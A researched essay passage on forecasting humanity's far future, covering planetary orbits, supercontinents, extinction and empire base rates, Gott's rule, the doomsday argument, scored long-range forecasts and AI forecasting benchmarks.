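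For most of the Sun's remaining life, passing stars are a greater danger to the planets' orbits than instabilities that begin inside the solar system, because those usually take billions of years to build up. Kaib and Raymond estimate the chance of the Earth being thrown out of the solar system or hitting another planet at about 0.2 per cent over 5 Gyr, or about 1 in 23,000 per 100 Myr if the risk is spread evenly. The risk over the next 100 Myr is probably lower still, because orbits typically take hundreds of millions of years or more to become unstable after a star has passed. The estimate leaves out encounters with giant gas clouds, whose effect on the planets is unknown.

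### Which ocean will close?

Geologists can measure how the continents are moving today and project those movements into the future. But plates change course over hundreds of millions of years, and geologists don't fully understand why.

Davies, Green and Duarte (2018), in *Back to the Future*, expect the continents to merge into a new supercontinent in 200 to 300 Myr. Supercontinents have formed several times before, most recently Pangaea, but the gaps between them range from roughly 350 to 700 Myr and are too irregular to date the next one on their own. The age of the ocean floor provides a second clue. As ocean floor cools, it becomes denser than the rock beneath it and eventually sinks back into the mantle, a process called *subduction*. Almost none of today's ocean floor is older than 200 Myr. Some of the Atlantic floor is already approaching that age, because the Atlantic opened as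 Pangaea broke up, starting about 180 Myr ago.

For the continents to merge, at least one ocean must close. Davies and colleagues used plate-modelling software to construct four versions:

| Supercontinent | Ocean that closes | Forms in about |
|---|---|---|
| Pangea Ultima | Atlantic | 250 Myr |
| Novopangea | Pacific | 200 Myr |
| Aurica | Atlantic and Pacific | 250 Myr |
| Amasia | Arctic | 200 Myr |

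The main uncertainty is where subduction will start. Old ocean floor is dense enough to sink, but it is stiff and attached to buoyant continents. Calculations suggest it cannot start sinking under its own weight, so subduction may have to spread from one ocean to another. The Atlantic already has two subduction zones, one in the Caribbean and one in the far south, which seem to have spread from the Pacific. A third may be moving in from the Mediterranean through Gibraltar. The Atlantic could begin to close if these zones spread along its coasts. Otherwise, it may keep widening while the Pacific shrinks.

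In the World Economic Forum's *This is what Earth might look like when the next supercontinent forms* (2018), Davies and colleagues judge Novopangea the most likely, because it only requires the continents to keep drifting as they do now. Curtin University researchers also expect the Pacific to close, because in their simulations the gradual cooling of the Earth makes ocean plates thinner and weaker, and young oceans such as the Atlantic become harder to close. They call the resulting supercontinent Amasia, although the table above uses that name for one that forms when the Arctic closes.

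### Heat on a supercontinent

The location of the next supercontinent matters for anything that has to live on it. In 2023 the climate scientist Alexander Farnsworth and colleagues simulated the climate of Pangea Ultima, which would straddle the equator. Farnsworth (2023), in *How the age of mammals could end*, describes how the share of land on which mammals could live shrinks as the simulation adds each change:

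| Conditions | Average land temperature | Habitable for mammals |
|---|---|---|
| Before industrialisation | about 5 °C | about 66% |
| Continents rearranged | about 24 °C | 54% |
| Sun also 2.5% brighter | about 25 °C | about 25% |
| Carbon dioxide also higher | 30–35 °C | 8–16% |

The brighter Sun adds only about 1 °C to the average temperature but halves the area habitable for mammals, probably because much of the land is already near their limit in summer. To survive the hottest months, mammals must be able to lose heat, which becomes dangerously difficult when the air is above 40 °C, or at lower temperatures if it is too humid for sweat to evaporate. The hottest months could exceed 40 °C across most of Pangea Ultima.

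The solar assumption is fairly safe, as the formula for the Sun's brightness gives an increase of 2.1 per cent over 250 Myr. The carbon dioxide assumption is more doubtful. Farnsworth's central figure is 613 ppm, up from about 420 ppm today, because chains of volcanoes would form as the Atlantic closed. But if rock weathering responded strongly to the warmth, it could remove much of the carbon dioxide, and the habitable share might stay closer to a quarter.

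The result could also change if the continents formed a different supercontinent, as Farnsworth's team acknowledges, according to Scimex's *If climate change doesn't get us, the supercontinent will*. Farnsworth attributes the warming from the rearranged continents mainly to Pangea Ultima's position on the equator. The forecast of extreme heat also assumes that the Atlantic closes, which Davies and colleagues consider less likely than the Pacific closing.

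Mammals might also evolve greater tolerance of heat, as they would have about as long to adapt as they have existed so far. Farnsworth is sceptical that they would. During a hot spell about 56 million years ago, mammals could move towards the poles, and temperatures began to fall after about 100,000 years. Pangea Ultima, however, would last for tens of millions of years, and its deserts would block the way to cooler land. None of this applies to machines, or to people who could cool their surroundings.

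### Counting catastrophes

Forecasters rely mostly on past frequency to predict sudden natural disasters. Asteroids at least 1 km across hit the Earth about once every 500,000 years, judging from craters and observed asteroids. Those 10 km across, like the one that struck when the dinosaurs died out, arrive roughly once every 100 to 200 million years. Flood basalts, outpourings of lava that can cover whole regions, begin about every 20 to 30 million years. Explosive super-eruptions are far more common, though estimates of the average interval range from under 20,000 years to several hundred thousand. There have been five mass extinctions in the past 500 million years.

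If events happen independently and at a steady average rate, the chance of none in 100 Myr is e^(−n), where n is the number expected in that time.

| Event | Assumed average interval | Expected in 100 Myr | Chance of none in 100 Myr | Chance in a given century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid of 1 km or more | 0.5 Myr | 200 | practically zero | 1 in 5,000 |
| Flood basalt begins | 25 Myr | 4 | 2% | 1 in 250,000 |
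| Mass extinction | 100 Myr | 1 | 37% | 1 in 1 million |
| Asteroid of 10 km or more | 150 Myr | 0.7 | 51% | 1 in 1.5 million |

The number of 1 km impacts in the next 100 Myr is therefore quite predictable. If the assumed rate is right, there is about a 95 per cent chance of between 172 and 228. Astronomers can track known asteroids and rule out impacts for a century or so, but close passes by planets make asteroids' orbits chaotic too, so the dates of later impacts can't be predicted. For any century in the distant future, the best available forecast is the average rate.

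Abrupt disturbances to the climate and oceans have occurred at irregular intervals. *The Silurian Hypothesis* (Schmidt and Frank, 2018) lists a selection of them, and the main ones in the past 200 million years happened about 183, 132, 120, 93, 56 and 40 million years ago. Adding the impact that coincided with the end of the dinosaurs, 66 million years ago, makes seven events. The average gap between them is 24 million years, but individual gaps range from 10 to 51 million. Several of the events coincided with volcanic activity. One likely mechanism is that magma pushed into carbon-rich rocks and baked out carbon dioxide or methane.

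For the rarest disasters, even the average rate is uncertain. A record of five mass extinctions in 500 Myr is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.3 per 100 Myr. Even if the rate stays constant, the chance of at least one in the next 100 Myr could therefore be anywhere from 28 to 90 per cent.

The rate of mass extinctions probably changes over time. *Why the Early Paleozoic was intrinsically prone to marine extinction* simulates how marine species cope with global warming under the continents and climates of different periods. Between 540 and 440 Myr ago, warming killed off about 6 per cent of the model's species. In later periods it killed off less than 1 per cent, so a disturbance that causes a mass extinction in one period might do much less damage in another. Farnsworth suggests that supercontinents make mass extinctions more likely, and says that most of the five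 major ones coincided with the formation of a supercontinent. But the most recent, which killed off the dinosaurs, came more than 100 Myr after Pangaea began to break up.

These are also extinction rates for wild species, which cannot store food or deflect an asteroid, so on their own they are weak evidence about whether a prepared civilisation would survive.

### What would remain of an industrial society

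If industrial society ended soon, geological processes would erase most of the physical evidence of it. Schmidt and Frank ask whether scientists could detect an industrial civilisation that existed on Earth millions of years before humans. They strongly doubt that there was one, but their analysis also shows how much evidence of today's society might survive.

Objects and skeletons would be very hard to find after about 4 Myr. Cities cover less than 1 per cent of the Earth's surface, and erosion or burial would remove most of that area from view. The oldest large land surface still exposed, in the Negev Desert, is only about 1.8 Myr old. Fossils are rare too. Palaeontologists have found only a few thousand nearly complete dinosaurs, or a handful for every 100,000 years that dinosaurs lived. A species that existed for only as long as *Homo sapiens* has might leave no known fossils.

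The longest-lasting trace would be a layer of sediment on the seabed. Deep-sea mud builds up by a few centimetres every 1,000 years at most, so 300 years of industry would produce about 1 cm. Burrowing animals would mix it with the mud above and below, which is why Schmidt and Frank expect a layer a few centimetres thick. Subduction would eventually remove even this layer. The oldest sediment now on the deep ocean floor is about 170 Myr old.

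A future geologist who found the layer might not recognise it as the work of a civilisation. Burning coal and oil changes the balance of carbon isotopes, while farming and industry leave unusual amounts of nitrogen and metals, but a natural warming 56 million years ago left many of the same signs. Plastics and other synthetic chemicals would be more distinctive, but nobody knows whether they can survive in sediment for millions of years.

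A large nuclear war would leave a clearer marker, plutonium-244, which has a half-life of about 81 million years and no known natural source except exploding stars. About 42 per cent of it would remain after 100 million years. A long-lived civilisation might leave fainter traces than a short-lived one, because it would probably have to pollute less each year to last.

If industrial societies had existed before, geologists might have missed them, so the geological record cannot provide a base rate for how long civilisations last. Geologists can, however, predict that most of today's ocean floor will have sunk into the mantle within about 200 Myr, whichever ocean closes first. Similarly, the averages, rates and outer limits of planetary orbits and asteroid impacts can be predicted much further ahead than individual positions and dates.

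## What past lifespans suggest about how long humanity will last

Forecasters have no earlier civilisations to count, so they look at the lifespans of species, empires and companies, many of which have ended. These lifespans can serve as a base rate for humanity only if humanity resembles those things in the ways that affect how long they last, which is hard to establish.

### Mammal species

Biologists measure extinction as the number of species lost each year out of every million. If the risk stays constant, a rate of 1 means that the average species lasts 1 Myr, and a rate of 2 means that it lasts half as long. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* uses a background rate of 2 extinctions per 10,000 species per century. This equals 2 per million per year, or an average lifespan of 500,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collect other estimates for mammals,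 which vary widely:

| Evidence | Extinctions per million per year | Average lifespan | Chance of lasting 100 Myr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil species, highest estimate | 1.8 | 0.6 Myr | e^(−180) |
| Fossil species from the past 66 Myr | 0.4 | 2.5 Myr | e^(−40) |
| Fossil genera (groups of related species) | 0.165 | 6 Myr | 1 in 15 million |
| Family trees built from DNA | 0.023 | 43 Myr | 10% |

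Only the DNA estimate gives a mammal species a realistic chance of lasting 100 Myr, and other researchers have criticised its method. *Homo sapiens* is still young compared with other hominins (humans and their extinct relatives). The fossils of a typical hominin species span about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the record, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 Myr.

A species can also vanish from the fossil record without dying out, because palaeontologists give a population's later fossils a new species name if it has changed enough. They call this *pseudoextinction*, and it means that species lifespans understate how long a line of descent lasts. Pseudoextinction would not end Earth-originating civilisation, which can pass from one species to the next.

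Looking only at the lines of descent that lasted would be just as misleading. This error is called *survivorship bias*. Every creature alive today belongs to a line that has survived for billions of years, but that does not show that survival is likely, because the lines that died out have no living members.

### Does age bring safety?

In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen used the lifespans of 25,000 groups of organisms to examine whether old groups are safer from extinction than new ones, according to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*. He plotted, on a logarithmic scale, the share of groups that survived to each age. *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion* explains that a constant extinction risk gives a straight line on such a graph, while the line gets steeper if the risk rises with age and flattens out if the risk falls.

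The lines were nearly straight. Van Valen later wrote in *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves* that, within the margin of error, extinction risk was constant for almost every group of ecologically similar organisms with usable data, although the level of risk differed between groups. A species that had already lasted 5 Myr was therefore no safer than a new one in the same group.

Biologists still dispute this "law of constant extinction", and *Origins of Biodiversity* cites evidence that extinction risk rises with age as well as evidence that it falls. The effect of age may depend on conditions. *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact* finds no link between age and extinction over the Late Cretaceous as a whole, but finds that older species died out faster during the dinosaurs' final 10 Myr. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic*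 finds that older insect lineages were also at greater risk during a mass extinction about 252 Myr ago. It finds no age effect in calmer periods, but its estimates for those periods are too imprecise to rule out a large one.

In other groups, including carnivores, young lineages are more likely to die out than old ones. Survivorship bias can produce this pattern even if no lineage's own extinction risk falls with age. Suppose half of all genera have a yearly extinction risk of 1 in a million and the other half 1 in 10 million. After 5 million years, fewer than 1 per cent of the high-risk genera remain, compared with 61 per cent of the low-risk ones. The average risk among the survivors is then a fifth of its starting value. Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026), in *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, apply a model of this kind to marine fossils and conclude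 that the bias accounts for the pattern.

This sorting has barely begun for humans, because at the rates in the table, most fragile species would also survive their first 300,000 years. Having lasted that long is therefore weak evidence that humans are a tough species. The dinosaur and insect results also suggest that groups that survive well under one set of conditions may not do so under another.

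### Empires, states and institutions

Empires end much sooner than species. Discover Magazine's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* describes Samuel Arbesman's 2011 analysis of 41 empires from between 3000 BC and AD 600. They lasted 220 years on average, and their lifespans roughly fitted a constant risk of collapse. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) repeated the analysis with 168 empires and found an average of 298 years. The median was 210, close to the 207 expected under a constant risk. A statistical test found no significant departure from constant risk, although the test was lenient because it used an average taken from the same data.

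A larger study, *The vulnerability of aging states* (Marten Scheffer and colleagues, 2023), found instead that a state's risk of ending rises over its first 200 years and then levels off. It used two databases, of 324 and 291 pre-modern states. A co-author writes in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that the pattern remained when they left out dynasties, which tend to be short-lived. The risk still rises much less with age for states than for people. A person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), so very few people live past 100.

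The studies disagree about the risk young states face. Ciliberti's test might have missed a modest rise in risk over the first two centuries, because the resulting lifespans would still look roughly exponential. Both studies imply a roughly constant risk for states older than 200 years, so the disagreement makes little difference over the periods that matter here.

Estimates of how long states last depend heavily on what counts as an ending. Elam, in what is now Iran, lasted 1,000 years in Arbesman's data and about 2,000 in Ciliberti's. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes the database that Scheffer's team used, which leaves Elam out as too uncertain. Arbesman lists Rome and Byzantium separately, at 400 and 350 years, whereas Ciliberti treats them as one empire that lasted over 1,000 years. In Kemp's dataset, an "end" can be a full collapse, a coup, or a change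 of political form such as Rome's move from republic to empire. Lifespans of states therefore show how often political arrangements change, and many of the people involved survived those changes.

Some institutions have lasted much longer. The Catholic Church is nearly 2,000 years old. The University of Bologna traditionally dates its origin to 1088, and Kongō Gumi, a Japanese temple builder founded in 578, stayed independent until 2006. Such examples can make institutions seem more durable than they are, because the sects, schools and firms that failed within a generation have mostly been forgotten.

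Researchers can count failed companies as well as surviving ones. *The mortality of companies* cites an argument by Alex Coad that company lifespans are close to exponential, which studies of Italian, Spanish and French firms support. Some theories predict that firms become rigid as they age, or too specialised to cope with a changing market, but Coad argues that these effects matter only at the extremes. A few very old firms are to be expected even if age brings no advantage. If a million firms each had a constant risk of failure and an average life of 50 years, about 45 would reach 500.

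### What humanity's survival so far rules out

The time humans have already survived is more direct evidence about natural dangers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply the constant-hazard formula to a survival time of 200,000 years, a cautious figure for the age of *Homo sapiens*. At a risk of 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of surviving that long would be only one in a million, so they treat any higher risk as practically ruled out. At 1 in 87,000 the chance would be 10 per cent, which makes higher risks unlikely but still possible. If they instead use the age of fossils found in Morocco, 315,000 years, the two limits fall to 1 in 23,000 and 1 in 137,000.

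The one in a million and the 10 per cent measure how likely humanity's survival would be at a given level of risk. They are not the probability of the risk being that high, which also depends on what one believed beforehand.

This reasoning may be flawed, because only a species that survives long enough to develop science can examine its own record, so the record might look reassuring however dangerous the world is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test this by modelling how long a species takes to become able to examine its record. If that step can happen by chance in any year, the bias is small. Even if the step is extremely unlikely, the 1 in 87,000 limit only loosens to about 1 in 53,000.

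The bias stays small because, in a very dangerous world, the few species that developed science would have done so early. Suppose species last 1,000 years on average and would normally need 1 million years to develop science. The few that developed it would typically have survived for only about 1,000 years by then, so a record of 200,000 years would still be strong evidence against a risk that high.

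This defence fails if developing science always takes close to 200,000 years. In that case every species able to study its past would have a record of at least that length, and could learn nothing about the risk from it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. If some communities made the change more than 100,000 years before others, the timing can't be that rigid.

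They also compare their limits with the frequency of known disasters. Super-eruptions evidently don't always kill off humanity. By one estimate they happen every 17,000 years, which would break the 1 in 87,000 limit if each one did. The most severe eruption of the past 2 million years happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found human communities in South Africa that thrived both before and after it.

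None of this applies to dangers that people have created, because those dangers were absent for almost all of human history. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If we assume, purely for illustration, that one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the 1 in 14,000 limit. Technology can also make natural hazards worse. For example, a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate.

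### Gott's argument from a random moment

In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to estimate how long something will last from its age alone. Suppose that the present is not a special moment in humanity's existence. The fraction of humanity's lifespan that has already passed, f, is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. There is a 95 per cent chance that f lies between 0.025 and 0.975. The ratio of future to past is

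(1 − f)/f

which is 39 when f is 0.025 and 1/39 when f is 0.975. If humanity is 200,000 years old, it therefore has between about 5,100 years and 7.8 Myr left, with 95 per cent confidence. More generally, the chance that the future will last more than Y times as long as the past is 1/(1 + Y). A further 100 Myr is 500 times humanity's past, so the chance of lasting that long is about 1 in 500.

One rule for predicting how long something will last uses only its age, and gives it an even chance of lasting that long again. The rule gives absurd answers when more is known. It gives a one-year-old an even chance of dying within a year, and a 90-year-old an even chance of living to 180. People know plenty about humanity besides its age, including how long other mammal species have lasted and how many nuclear weapons exist.

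Gott's formula can also be derived without assuming that we are observing at a random moment. Suppose the hazard rate is constant but unknown, much as in Ord's calculation, and that every possible rate initially seemed equally likely. Something that has already lasted t years then has a t/(t + s) chance of lasting another s years. This derivation makes the assumptions easier to judge. Treating all rates as equally likely might suit someone who knows nothing about the subject, but a constant rate is hard to defend for humanity, which has only recently developed nuclear weapons.

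Even a person who accepts the rule has to choose what to measure:

| What is lasting | Age | Future with 95% confidence | Chance of another 100 Myr |
|---|---|---|---|
| A society with nuclear weapons | 81 years | 2 to 3,200 years | 1 in 1.2 million |
| A society with writing | 5,100 years | 130 to 200,000 years | 1 in 20,000 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 years | 5,100 years to 7.8 Myr | 1 in 500 |
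| The genus *Homo* | 2 Myr | 51,000 years to 78 Myr | 1 in 50 |

The rows describe different things, so they don't strictly contradict one another. For example, a society could give up nuclear weapons and carry on. But today's civilisation belongs to all four classes, and the rule doesn't specify which one to use to forecast its survival.

### The doomsday argument

The *doomsday argument*, which the physicist Brandon Carter devised and the philosopher John Leslie developed, uses a person's place in the order of human births instead of a moment in time. *Universal Doomsday* (Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin, 2013) sets it out with two possible fates. In the first, humanity dies out soon, and the total number of people who ever live is not much larger than the number born so far. In the second, humanity spreads to other planets and the total is R times as large, where R could easily be a billion.

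Now imagine people who don't know when they were born and might be any human at all. If humanity is short-lived, they are certain to be among the early humans. If it is long-lived, the chance is only 1 in R. When they learn that they are in fact early, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(long-lived, given early) = P(long-lived) / [P(long-lived) + R × P(short-lived)]

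If the odds are even beforehand and R is a billion, the chance of a long future falls to one in a billion. Unlike Gott's rule, this formula takes prior knowledge into account, but only extreme confidence in a long future changes the result much. A person would have to start out about 99.9999999 per cent sure of a long future to end up with even odds of one.

The result changes if the universe contains many civilisations. A random observer is then R times as likely to belong to a particular long-lived civilisation as to a particular short-lived one, because the long-lived one has R times as many members. But only 1 in R of those members is early. The two effects cancel, so an early observer's chance of being in a long-lived civilisation equals the fraction of civilisations that are long-lived.

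A milder form of the pessimistic argument still applies, because nobody knows what fraction of civilisations are long-lived. If most are short-lived, a larger share of all observers are early ones. Being early is therefore evidence that long-lived civilisations are rare, which makes humanity's prospects worse. Gerig and colleagues call this the *universal doomsday argument*. If every possible fraction seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of a long future becomes about 1/ln R, where ln is the natural logarithm. This is 7 per cent if R is a million and 5 per cent if R is a billion.

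These figures assume that civilisations face a single threat. If they face several independent threats, and the fraction that survive each one could equally well be anything from 0 to 1, their formula gives the following chances with R at a billion:

| Number of threats | Chance of a long future before the argument | Chance after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.07% |
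| 5 | 3% | 0.003% |

The results depend heavily on guesses about threats that nobody has thought of. Gerig and colleagues also consider cases in which half of all civilisations survive each threat, but the number of threats is unknown. They try two guesses about the number, which both imply about a 40 per cent chance of a long future before the argument is applied. (The paper prints 80 per cent, but its formulas give 40.) The argument lowers that chance to about 2 per cent if large numbers of threats are assumed to be very improbable, and to 4 in a million if they are assumed to be somewhat less improbable. It greatly magnifies a small difference between the two guesses, and no evidence favours either guess over the other.

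Some philosophers reject the starting point and instead adopt the *self-indication assumption*, under which people should reason as if they were drawn at random from all possible observers, including those in universes that may not be real. Their own existence then counts as evidence for theories with more observers. This exactly cancels the doomsday argument in both forms and leaves the odds as they were. But the assumption also implies that a person could become almost certain that the universe contains a great many observers without making any astronomical observations, which many philosophers find hard to accept. Gerig and colleagues disagree among themselves about the assumption.

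It is also unclear who should count as an observer. If only *Homo sapiens* counts, births could end because people's descendants had become another species or machines, while Earth-originating civilisation continued. Counting every successor avoids this problem, but then people today must reason as if they could have been machines living a million years from now. Any class that includes both present people and a far larger number of successors leads to a similar warning, but defenders of the argument still have to justify putting them in one class.

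### Which comparison fits a technological civilisation?

The lifespans of empires are a poor guide to how long civilisation as a whole will last. If literate society had faced the same yearly risk as one of Ciliberti's empires, its chance of lasting 5,100 years would have been about 1 in 27 million. It survived because empires fell at different times, and their neighbours or successors kept going. A single worldwide civilisation would have no neighbours to preserve its skills and no outside rivals to conquer it. Ciliberti suggests that competition with neighbouring states may explain why old empires are no safer than young ones.

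A mammal species is a better comparison for natural hazards, since humans are mammals. Humans probably have an advantage over most other mammals, because they are numerous, live almost everywhere and eat almost anything. But they are also the only mammals that have been able to deflect an asteroid or build a nuclear weapon. Technology removes some risks and adds others, and the fossil record can't show which effect is larger.

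Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2022), in *The Case for Technosignatures*, argue that Earth's past is a poor guide to how long its technology will last. Survivors of a catastrophe could redevelop technology, perhaps quickly if they kept some knowledge and equipment. Humans are also the first species on Earth able to prevent their own extinction, for example by stopping pandemics or settling elsewhere in the solar system. Machines don't need a habitable planet, as the working rovers on Mars show. They conclude that the distribution of possible lifespans has a long tail, with a few technologies lasting billions of years.

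They define the lifespan of technology as the time for which astronomers could detect it from other stars. Solar panels on an airless moon might remain detectable for hundreds of millions of years after their builders had died out, and that time would count towards the total. Technology built by another species that evolved on Earth after humans were gone would also count. Neither would mean that Earth-originating civilisation had survived.

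A few very long-lived civilisations can also raise the average lifespan without raising the typical one. Suppose that 99 civilisations in 100 last 1,000 years and the other lasts a billion. The average is then about 10 Myr. This is encouraging for an astronomer hoping to find a civilisation, because the long-lived ones are around for so much longer. But a new civilisation would have only a 1 per cent chance of lasting more than 1,000 years. Wright and colleagues give good reasons to think that very long lifespans are possible, but they don't estimate what share of civilisations achieve them.

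## The record of long-range forecasts and why accuracy falls with time

People who know a lot about a particular country or technology ought to make better forecasts about it than a base rate, which treats every case in a class alike. Researchers can test this by scoring forecasts whose target dates have passed. The best evidence of this kind reaches 25 years ahead. No known dataset of scored forecasts covers more than a century, which is a millionth of 100 million years.

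### Nuclear weapons and borders

In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and well-educated generalists to forecast political events up to 25 years away. The periods they covered had all ended by 2022, and *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

The 1988 group had 13 forecasters, four of them specialists in nuclear weapons. The 1997 group had 34, including 11 nuclear specialists and nine specialists in border disputes. Both groups gave the probability that each of 21 candidates, almost all of them countries, would test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. Questions that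 were too hard, such as who would be the American president in 25 years, or too easy, such as whether Iceland would build a bomb, would have been poor tests of skill.

Tetlock and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not. Always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25.

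| Question | Share that happened | Base rate's score | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

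The base rate is hard to beat here because it uses the frequencies that actually occurred, which nobody could have known in advance. Even so, the nuclear specialists' error at 25 years was half that of the base rate. On average they had given a 72 per cent chance to the cases in which a country became a declared nuclear power (India, Pakistan and North Korea), and 9 per cent to the other cases. The generalists' averages were 52 and 13 per cent.

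Knowing about border disputes, by contrast, gave no advantage. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while political science has fewer reliable principles to explain why countries break up.

Accuracy also fell faster for borders, where the average error grew by about 0.005 a year, compared with 0.002 for nuclear weapons. Some of that growth came from more borders changing over time, which raises the base rate's error too. But the forecasters' lead over the base rate shrank, from about a third less error at 5 and 10 years to about an eighth less at 25 years.

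The study has serious weaknesses, which it acknowledges. It had few forecasters, and they spent about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, so 65 per cent of answers were zero. Only three countries acquired nuclear weapons, and the questions covered a fairly calm period. A single nuclear war would also have changed the ranking. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave a 5 per cent chance of one within ten years, and the generalists gave 13 per cent. If a war had broken out in that time, the average score on the nuclear war questions would have been 0.85 for the specialists and 0.73 for the generalists (lower is better).

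The same people estimated the chance of nuclear war within a century, a forecast nobody can score until 2097. The specialists averaged 40 per cent and the generalists 42. If the risk is steady, the specialists' 5 per cent per decade does add up to 40 per cent over a century, but the generalists' 13 per cent per decade adds up to 75. The specialists were therefore more consistent, as well as more accurate over the first 25 years. But because the two groups gave nearly the same answer for the century, knowing which had the better record doesn't help to decide what the chance really is.

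### Older forecasts

Many people made long-range forecasts before Tetlock, and scoring those would avoid waiting decades for new ones to come due. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser studied these older forecasts for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and concluded that very little could be learned from them.

Many old long-range forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would arrive between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for what counted as reliable. Others are precise but hard to check, such as a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. Some are easy to score, like another 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000, which was about 3 per cent too high. However, a forecaster can build an excellent record by sticking to easy questions, and few of the old studies include anything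 like a base rate for comparison. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, and they had little reason to be careful because hardly anyone planned to check their answers.

In 2013 Fye and colleagues scored a large set of technology forecasts. Muehlhauser praised the openness of their methods but was not convinced by their *null model*, the estimate of how often random forecasts would have been right. Without a sound null model, a high success rate might reflect either skill or easy questions. Muehlhauser commissioned the same researchers to do a follow-up study of longer-range forecasts. They treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen around a certain year, though some forecasts don't fit that form well, and Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the study.

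### AI forecasters

AI systems have recently become about as good as the best human forecasters on short-range questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (July 2025) found that leading language models scored better than the human crowd but much worse than experts. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (November 2025) matched *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, on the ForecastBench test, but it was less accurate than market prices on a harder set of questions.

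Several AI systems had reached the superforecasters' level by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, although the comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024. In another series of contests, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead in summer 2026 was 0.26 points, far too small to rule out luck.

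AI forecasters have not existed for long enough to show how accurate they are beyond a few years. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the ForecastBench questions with known answers are mostly those with the shortest horizons. (Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the comparison.) The institute also publishes AI estimates of catastrophic risks, described in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), alongside an expert estimate of a 2 per cent chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050, which nobody can score for decades.

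People who forecast such risks have the same problem. In 2022 the institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about long-term dangers to humanity. By mid-2025 it could score their answers to 38 near-term questions, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate.

A quicker test would be to ask an AI system to predict the events of past decades, but an ordinary language model's training data already includes what happened. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, found that this information leaked into models' predictions of election winners. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, tried to avoid the problem by training a model only on text from before 1931. They measured how improbable nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events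 were according to the model. The average improbability rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

We would expect a plateau if 1930s libraries held clues to the next few decades but only general regularities beyond that. But the measure also picks up unfamiliar words, so a dull sentence about computers might score as highly as a report of a truly surprising event. The filtering was also imperfect, and the model contains some details of the Second World War. The experiment is ingenious, but it doesn't yet show how well the model forecasts.

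### Popper's argument about knowledge

The record is too short to show how accurate forecasts are at longer range, so much of the case for pessimism is theoretical. The best-known argument is from Karl Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), and the blog post *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion* quotes it in full and defends it. Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, he said, because anyone who could state a future discovery would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, and that there can be no science of history comparable to physics.

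Popper limited the conclusion to developments that depend on new knowledge, and accepted predictions about what will happen under given conditions. The conclusion therefore still allows many predictions. For example, the Sun will brighten whatever anyone discovers, although a future discovery might determine whether the Earth overheats as a result.

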